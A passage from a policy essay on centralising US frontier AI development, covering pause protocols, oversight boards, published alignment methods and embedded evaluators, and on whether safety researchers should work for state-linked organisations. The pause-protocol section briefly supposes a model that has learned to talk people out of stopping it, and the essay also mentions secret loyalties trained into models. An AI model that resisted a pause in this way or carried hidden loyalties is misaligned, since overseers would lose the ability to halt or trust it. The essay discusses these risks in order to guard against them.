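The merger would weaken outside checking most. Before it, 200 safety researchers at rival labs know how to train a frontier model and would be glad to find a fault in any given lab's work. Afterwards, the only outside experts would be at government test bodies, universities and non-profits, and the project might recruit many of them. Forethought worries in particular about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Such a plot would be easier to hide with fewer independent experts to examine the model.

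Individual researchers would also lose the bargaining power of being able to leave for a competitor. Leaving the only project would mean giving up frontier research, and losing a security clearance could have the same effect. They would have more power if they acted together, because the government couldn't hire replacements from a rival lab. But federal employees cannot legally strike, and secrecy would make it harder to organise or to explain themselves to the public.

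The merger would therefore give safety research far more resources if its leaders chose to, but it would reduce outside checking and bargaining power whatever they chose.

### Rules for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous if it happens, and takes no position on whether it should. She announces four priorities but names only three. The first is to keep assessing how hard alignment is. For example, if fixes for deception stop working as models grow, the project should take that as evidence that alignment is hard. The second is to keep open the option of giving up the race. The third is to plan from the start for what the country will do if it succeeds, preferably something non-violent that leaves other states their sovereignty.

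The paper then proposes seven safety features:

| Feature | How it should work | What it needs from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and when a model shows a listed ability | Little, apart from stronger legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Pause protocols | Any technical staff member can stop a training run, but longer pauses need more senior approval | A president who will accept a long pause |
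| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts vote on whether to train or use each major model | An act of Congress that makes the votes binding |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the project's safety practices, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | An auditor whom the president doesn't dismiss |
| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks China's progress and plans for crises such as stolen weights or a coup inside the project | Leaders who will believe a report that China is behind |
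| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI | Money, and eventually an agreement |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how far AI may speed up AI research, and lists safety work for AI systems to do | Leaders who will keep to the limit even if a rival has none |

The pause protocol resembles the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line. A worried researcher would contact one designated colleague, who would halt the training run. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams, and the board would make the final decision. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same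 colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection for security reasons.

A researcher with a less urgent objection could use a dissent channel based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, three people review the case, and ideally they come from outside the employee's chain of command. In the AI project, someone else could present the objection so the researcher could stay anonymous. This would improve on the usual channels, which often only let leaders know that somebody disagrees.

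The AI board is modeled on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The nuclear board has up to five expert members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. The Energy Department must respond to the nuclear board's recommendations but can reject them. The AI board, by contrast, could forbid a training run. Technical teams would have to present a safety case before and after training, before using the model internally, and before giving it new powers. At each point, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

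A project director could set up the reports, the dissent panel and the separate research teams without asking anyone. The board and the auditor depend much more on politicians. The paper suggests a special inspector general for the audit, but a president could dismiss that person, as President Trump has dismissed other inspectors general.

The pause rule would be the hardest to keep. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project that followed the rules would have to stop and wait for scientific breakthroughs. The paper says the project should accept this. But a government that had merged its labs to win a race would have little incentive to create a board that could make it wait, and if it did create one, it would have good reason to weaken it later.

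### Publishing alignment methods

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, proposes a way to reduce the harm a closed project would do to research elsewhere. A government would keep its most capable models secret but publish its alignment methods, including training code, tests and the results of attacks on its own safeguards. An independent body like NIST would decide what counts as alignment. According to the essay, these methods give no advantage over other countries, so a government can publish them and make everyone's AI safer without giving up any strategic advantage.

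That is probably true of a test for hidden deception. It is less true of methods that make a model follow instructions, because those also make it more useful. The essay concedes this and proposes removing sensitive details where possible. A general might also object that if China is holding back a military system because it can't control it, an American paper that solves the problem could let China deploy it. Someone who mainly fears a loss of control would still publish the paper, but someone who mainly fears China might not. A military sponsor is more likely to be in the second group, so the policy would need a law behind it, as the essay accepts.

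### Three judgements on centralisation

Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Its main reason is that a single project would concentrate power. The project would have no competitors to expose its abuses and no commercial need to share its best systems, and it would work very closely with the president. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power. The same concern applies to Ackerman's proposal to nationalise AI companies to take the technology away from oligarchs, since nationalisation would leave even fewer people in control.

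Barnett and Scher also oppose a national project, but they worry more about loss of control. They compare such a project with today's light regulation and with a coordinated international halt to dangerous AI development, which they prefer.

| Risk | Light regulation | US national project | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High | Low |
| Misuse | High | Low | Low |
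| War | Medium | High | Low |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other harmful lock-in | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements. The ratings imply that centralisation would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but make war and dictatorship more likely. The project could also fail if, for example, it ran short of chips or China overtook it. One important advantage, according to Barnett and Scher, is that a government could more easily stop one project than several. For someone who thinks a halt will be necessary, this may be the best reason to centralise, but it depends on the people running the project agreeing to stop.

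Belfield compares private companies, a national project and a partnership in which the United States leads its allies and works with companies. He ranks the national project first for security but last for avoiding races, war and misuse. He ranks the allied partnership first on those three and on safety and legitimacy. Its members would have to share evidence with each other, and a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack using a system that several governments were watching. The partnership would start with a pilot model, grow one generation at a time, and later absorb private projects by getting the most advanced chips first. Finally, it would seek agreements with rivals such as China.

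Belfield ranks the partnership as the least feasible option, and events since 2024 have made it look even less feasible. It was attractive partly because it would share costs that might become too large for companies, but companies have kept paying for frontier AI themselves. The June export letter to Anthropic also made no exception for allies. Belfield acknowledges that even an allied project would concentrate power and might push everyone towards one way of training models.

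None of these writers thinks that merging the labs would make AI safe by itself. Forethought argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It describes two compromises. In one, a central project would do only the first, most expensive stage of training, test the resulting models for safety, then let competing companies adapt and sell models close to its best. In the other, the labs would stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

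The second compromise looks better for safety research because it would keep several employers and sets of critics. The central body could also require each lab, as a condition of approval, to open its models to some of the other labs' safety researchers. This would give researchers some of the extra access they would get from a merger, although the labs would resist showing their methods to competitors.

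## Whether a safety researcher should work in a state-linked organisation

Safety researchers can choose among employers as long as several labs and public bodies compete for them, and some of the jobs will involve a military customer or sponsor. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his debate with J. J. C. Smart about the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

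George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who would probably speed up the research. He is making the offer partly to keep this other man out.

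A utilitarian would say that George should obviously accept. Williams disagreed. He thought people have a special responsibility for their own actions that they don't have for other people's. He also thought it absurd to expect a man to give up a commitment he has built his life around just because someone else's plans have changed which choice has the best consequences.

A safety researcher in George's position has three separate questions to answer: what difference taking the job would make, what they are responsible for, and how the job would change them. The older chemist addresses only the first. George could agree with everything he says and still refuse, because George would be the one working on the weapons, or because he fears what ten years in that laboratory would do to his judgement.

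George would be useful mainly because he would work with less zeal than his rival, whereas an AI safety researcher hopes to help by doing the job well. She also has more choice than George. Williams admitted that critics could accuse his example of arbitrarily restricting George's alternatives, and few alignment researchers in 2026 have to choose between a single defence job and unemployment. She should therefore compare the job with her best alternative, as well as comparing herself with whoever would replace her.

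### The argument for joining

The usual argument runs like this:

1. The work will go ahead whether or not I join.
2. People on the inside can shape it.
3. Safety skills are scarce there, so one more specialist adds a lot.
4. If it goes badly, I can leave.
5. So I should join.

People who give career advice disagree about where this argument applies. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of UK AISI, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that this is an especially good time for technical people to work in government. He thinks few places are better for someone early in their career who wants a public mission, advanced safety research and good mentors together. Some critics tell engineers never to work at a frontier lab, because they expect even safety work there to speed up dangerous AI. Several of the alternatives they recommend are government institutes, so they object to building frontier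 models, not to working for the state.

### Whether someone else would do the job

Replaceability is the idea that a worker's effect is the difference between what she does and what the next candidate would have done. If the next candidate is nearly as good, the worker adds little benefit or harm.

The third premise undermines this reasoning. If safety specialists are scarce, the job may stay empty when a researcher turns it down. By accepting, she therefore adds more safety work but also more of whatever harm the job does, because the agency might have had to delay its targeting system without her. She has to assume she is equally hard to replace when she counts the harm and the benefit.

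The argument can still hold if the military and safety parts of the job need different skills. Plenty of engineers can connect a model to a drone's camera, but few can tell whether the model has learned to deceive its testers. A specialist who does both might improve safety a great deal while adding very little to the harm.

Taking a job also affects where the rejected candidate works. The keen chemist whom George keeps out may take a job at another weapons laboratory, where he might replace somebody less capable. Nobody can trace these effects very far, but a researcher can still learn something by asking the employer how long the job has been vacant and how many other finalists could have done it.

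### Complicity

A researcher may share responsibility for what an organisation does even if their own work makes no difference to the outcome. A getaway driver is still guilty if someone else would have taken the job. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it whether or not their own contribution mattered. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference.

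Refusing raises moral problems too. If a researcher turns down a job testing a weapon and the weapon later hits a school because of a fault she would have found, a utilitarian would hold her as responsible as if she had caused the fault. Williams called this "negative responsibility" and rejected it in that strong form, but he didn't think consequences were irrelevant. In his other famous case, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should accept.

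A safety researcher who joins a defence programme has only a forecast of what her work will prevent, and she has an interest in believing it. Jim, by contrast, knows what will happen whichever way he chooses, and the captives are in front of him. This difference weakens the argument some safety researchers might make that they are in Jim's position, not George's, because AI could kill a great many people.

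Complicity also comes in degrees. Someone who trains a model to choose targets contributes more directly to a strike than someone who tests the model and can reject it. Many people think their country needs armed forces with weapons that work as intended. They may object to particular uses of AI, such as spying on protesters, without objecting to defence work in general.

It seems best for a researcher to decide first what work she would refuse however much good she expected it to do, and then to use estimates of impact to choose among the remaining jobs. This takes Williams's point seriously without ignoring consequences. If she shares George's view of weapons, she would rule out some jobs at once.

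### How much insiders can change

New recruits rarely decide anything important. In secret programmes, managers often share the most sensitive information only with senior staff, so a junior researcher may not know what she should object to. People who object also often lose goodwill they may need later.

Some researchers join partly so that they can warn outsiders if something goes badly wrong. They may be able to do this only once, because managers can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work, and the law protects whistleblowers least in classified programmes. They would also have to decide when to speak out. The evidence may build up gradually over two years, and evidence that looks damning to a specialist may look like a technical dispute to a member of Congress.

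Insiders have more influence over technical details than over larger decisions. A researcher who writes the acceptance test for a drone's vision system can decide whether the test includes refugees' carts as well as army lorries, and a general is unlikely to overrule her. Her choice can save lives, but it won't change whether the army buys the drone or where it flies. Irving's time at UK AISI shows that technical staff can sometimes reach ministers, but he joined as a research director, and a new graduate is unlikely to get the same access.

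### Safety work that speeds things up or lends credibility

Safety specialists are scarce, but hiring one may not make anyone safer, because methods that make a model easier to control also make it more useful. Training models on people's preferences, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted.

Militaries may make little use of an unreliable system until somebody makes it reliable. For example, a researcher might reduce a targeting system's mistakes from one strike in 20 to one in 200. But if commanders then trust the system enough to order twenty times as many strikes, the number of mistakes doubles. Whether the researcher has done harm depends on what the extra strikes replaced. If they replaced less accurate bombing, she may still have saved lives.

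A respected researcher can also make an organisation look safer than it is. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged edition of his essay, Williams answers the worry that George might set a bad example by saying that George's position isn't public enough for it to matter. It could matter for a well-known alignment researcher, because her new employer may announce her appointment and younger researchers may take it as a sign that the organisation is sound.

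This can happen even when nobody intends it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that people were treating it as an auditor. It said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". An individual researcher can likewise say publicly what she could and couldn't check, if her contract allows it.

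### Why leaving gets harder

Secrecy, like a high salary or unvested shares, can make a job hard to leave. After four years of classified work, a researcher may have no recent papers to show another employer, and she may have to submit future ones for government review. Williams was suspicious of arguments that George should refuse the job because it might have such remote effects on his later life. He thought people often accept weak evidence for these effects because they want to reach the respectable answer. In classified work, however, the restrictions are fairly certain, because the researcher agrees to them in writing.

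Discretion also becomes a habit. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how staff use a code name such as "playful-panda" for an unreleased model, even when both people in a conversation know whose model it is. METR also praises employees who handle secrets carefully. These precautions are sensible, and METR publishes much of its work. But in a programme where almost everything is secret, a researcher can discuss her doubts in detail only with colleagues, all of whom have so far decided to stay.

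A safety researcher in a state-linked organisation can find it hard to judge how the job is changing her. Bernard Williams argued that bad feelings about a course of action express a belief that it is wrong, so they aren't just unpleasant experiences to weigh against the benefits. If the feelings fade after a year, she may have learned that the work is better than she feared, or she may have stopped asking whether it is wrong. Before she starts, she could write down what would make her resign and give a copy to a friend outside the organisation. Having six months of living expenses saved would make it easier to resign if those conditions were met.

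### Evaluators placed inside labs

Since autumn 2026, researchers have also been able to study a lab's unreleased models by working at the lab for an outside evaluator. Evaluators used to get most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while only the company is using a model. It also argues that the danger depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by testing only the model. As an evaluator, Apollo would benefit from better access, but both points seem right.

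Of the jobs this section compares, the one at METR has the weakest link to the state. Donations fund METR, though it is a partner of UK AISI and belongs to a consortium run by NIST. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

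METR staff had by then been at Anthropic for two months, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, conducted about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

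METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few employees could publish such a disagreement with their own company.

But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

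Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks safety researchers shouldn't work in state-linked organisations. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR isn't independent enough. Some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with lab staff. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that apply to accountants.

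In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with several companies, METR acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return next year has a reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic sensibly says that evaluators shouldn't hold its shares, though they can depend on access as much as on money.

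OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

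That last condition could matter a great deal. If an engineer mentions over lunch that the monitoring system was off for a week, the evaluator may have no other proof of it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can at least say that it declined and explain how this limits the report.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. The job still gives an individual researcher unusually good access and a real chance to publish criticism, though she, like most employees, can't stop a release.

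### Five posts compared

| Post | Access | Publishing | Say over deployment | Ease of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government safety institute | Several companies' unreleased models, by agreement | Often possible at UK AISI; CAISI has stopped publishing evaluations of frontier models | Advice only | Fairly easy, though some secrets go with the job |
| Lab safety team with military customers | Deepest, but only to one company's models, and often with little view of classified uses | What the company allows | Can help change the model, but executives decide who may buy it | Other jobs are plentiful, but leaving may mean giving up shares |
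| Defence research agency | Military data and systems, with models mostly from companies | Varies by programme | Some say over which tools the armed forces get, little over their use | Fixed terms help, but secrecy duties continue |
| Independent evaluator inside labs | Employee-like at Anthropic, narrower at OpenAI | Can publish conclusions, but the company may redact evidence | None beyond persuasion and publicity | Easy, apart from continuing confidentiality |
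| University group with defence funding | Open models and whatever the sponsor shares | Usually free for basic research | Almost none | Easy for a professor, harder for a student who lives on the grant |

A job at a defence research agency may involve less research than the name suggests. DARPA runs no research laboratories. Its programme managers typically serve for three to five years, choose a problem, and pay companies and universities to work on it. A safety researcher in that role could require every team on a $50 million programme to measure how often its system fails without warning. That is more influence over other people's research than most professors have. She would do little research herself, and another part of the Pentagon would decide how to use the results.

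University groups have the clearest rules on publishing. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify research that it needs to keep secret. Some grants for more applied work require the sponsor's approval before publication, so it matters whether a project is labelled basic or applied. Some universities keep secret work off campus. MIT, for example, does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, which it runs for the Pentagon.

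The lab safety team is the hardest of the five to judge from outside. A researcher there might spend nearly all her time on a model that schoolteachers and accountants use, and the Pentagon might then buy it too. Without a clearance, she may never learn how the Pentagon uses it.

Two researchers with the same values could sensibly choose differently. Someone with a new method for reading a model's internal activity needs deep access, and a lab is probably the best place to get it. Someone whose main worry is that companies hide bad results would do better at an evaluator or UK AISI, where she could publish. The defence agency best suits someone who accepts military work and wants to improve how the armed forces test what they buy.

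### An example with invented numbers

Nadia has a method for detecting when an AI system is about to make a serious mistake, and offers from two employers. At a government safety institute she would test the method on frontier models and publish it. At a defence research agency she would build it into a targeting system. She estimates the value of each job as:

added research value × chance that someone adopts the research − added harm

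"Added" benefit or harm is the difference from what the next candidate would have caused. The numbers below are invented, and one point of harm cancels one point of benefit.

| | Safety institute | Defence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research, if adopted | 50 | 75 |
| What the next candidate would have achieved | 10 | 15 |
| Added research value | 40 | 60 |
| Chance of adoption | 30% | 50% |
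| Harm that comes from the job | 10 | 60 |
| What the next candidate would have caused | 8 | 48 |
| Added harm | 2 | 12 |
| Result | 40 × 0.3 − 2 = 10 | 60 × 0.5 − 12 = 18 |

The defence agency ranks higher in Nadia's comparison, even though its work does six times as much harm. She assumes that the next candidate would cause 80 percent of the harm in either job, so she counts only the remaining 20 percent as hers.

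If the next candidate would have caused only 60 percent of the harm, the agency's added harm rises from 12 to 24 and its score falls to 6. The institute's score falls only to 8, so the institute is now the better choice, as it is whenever the figure is below 64 percent. If nobody else would have taken either job, Nadia should count all of the research and all of the harm, which gives the institute a score of 5 and the agency minus 22.5.

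The answer also reverses if the chance of adoption at the agency falls from 50 to 35 percent, because the agency then scores 9 and the institute still scores 10. But Nadia can investigate that figure by asking what happened to the agency's last five research projects. She has much less evidence about the person the agency would hire in her place. She therefore has most reason to distrust the assumption about replaceability, particularly because it lets her discount harm without changing anything about the work.

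The calculation also leaves out complicity. Nadia's distress about helping to build a weapon would express a belief that the work is wrong, so Williams would think she had misunderstood her own objection if she subtracted, say, three points for it. She should settle whether she holds that belief before she calculates anything.

### Questions to settle before signing

Candidates should ask questions before accepting, when employers are most willing to negotiate, and get the answers in writing so that a record remains if the manager leaves. They should first ask what the team is supposed to find out and who can change that mandate. At UK AISI, ministers can change it at any time. It also helps to ask what the team stopped working on in the past year and why.

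The researcher needs to know who approves papers, how long they may take and what happens if they don't reply. A promise that staff "can publish" means little if approval takes a year. METR's agreement with Anthropic suggests a clause that would also be useful for individuals, giving them the right to say that someone withheld information and whether the conclusion depended on it.

The reporting line determines who sees a bad result first. If that person's promotion depends on deploying the system on time, the result may go no further. A candidate could ask her prospective manager for an example of a safety finding that delayed a project. Classification may limit the details, but if the manager can't think of an example even in outline, she has some reason to doubt that safety findings affect decisions there.

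A safety researcher should also ask whether the employer can move her to weapons work. She might join a defence body to study why models give false answers and, after a reorganisation, be assigned to improve a missile's guidance. The law is unlikely to protect her if she refuses, so she needs an answer before she joins. A company may agree in writing that she can decline such work, but a government manager may have no authority to promise that. In that case, she should ask how often such moves happen and how much notice she would have to give if she resigned.

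Finally, she should find out which obligations to the employer will continue after she leaves. These may include confidentiality, limits on joining a competitor, and prepublication review. She should ask for the forms and show them to a lawyer. The standard American secrecy agreement, Form 312, binds people for life unless the government releases them in writing. People who handle certain intelligence material sign a second one, Form 4414, which adds a duty to submit writing for review. Both forms are public, so she can read them before she applies.
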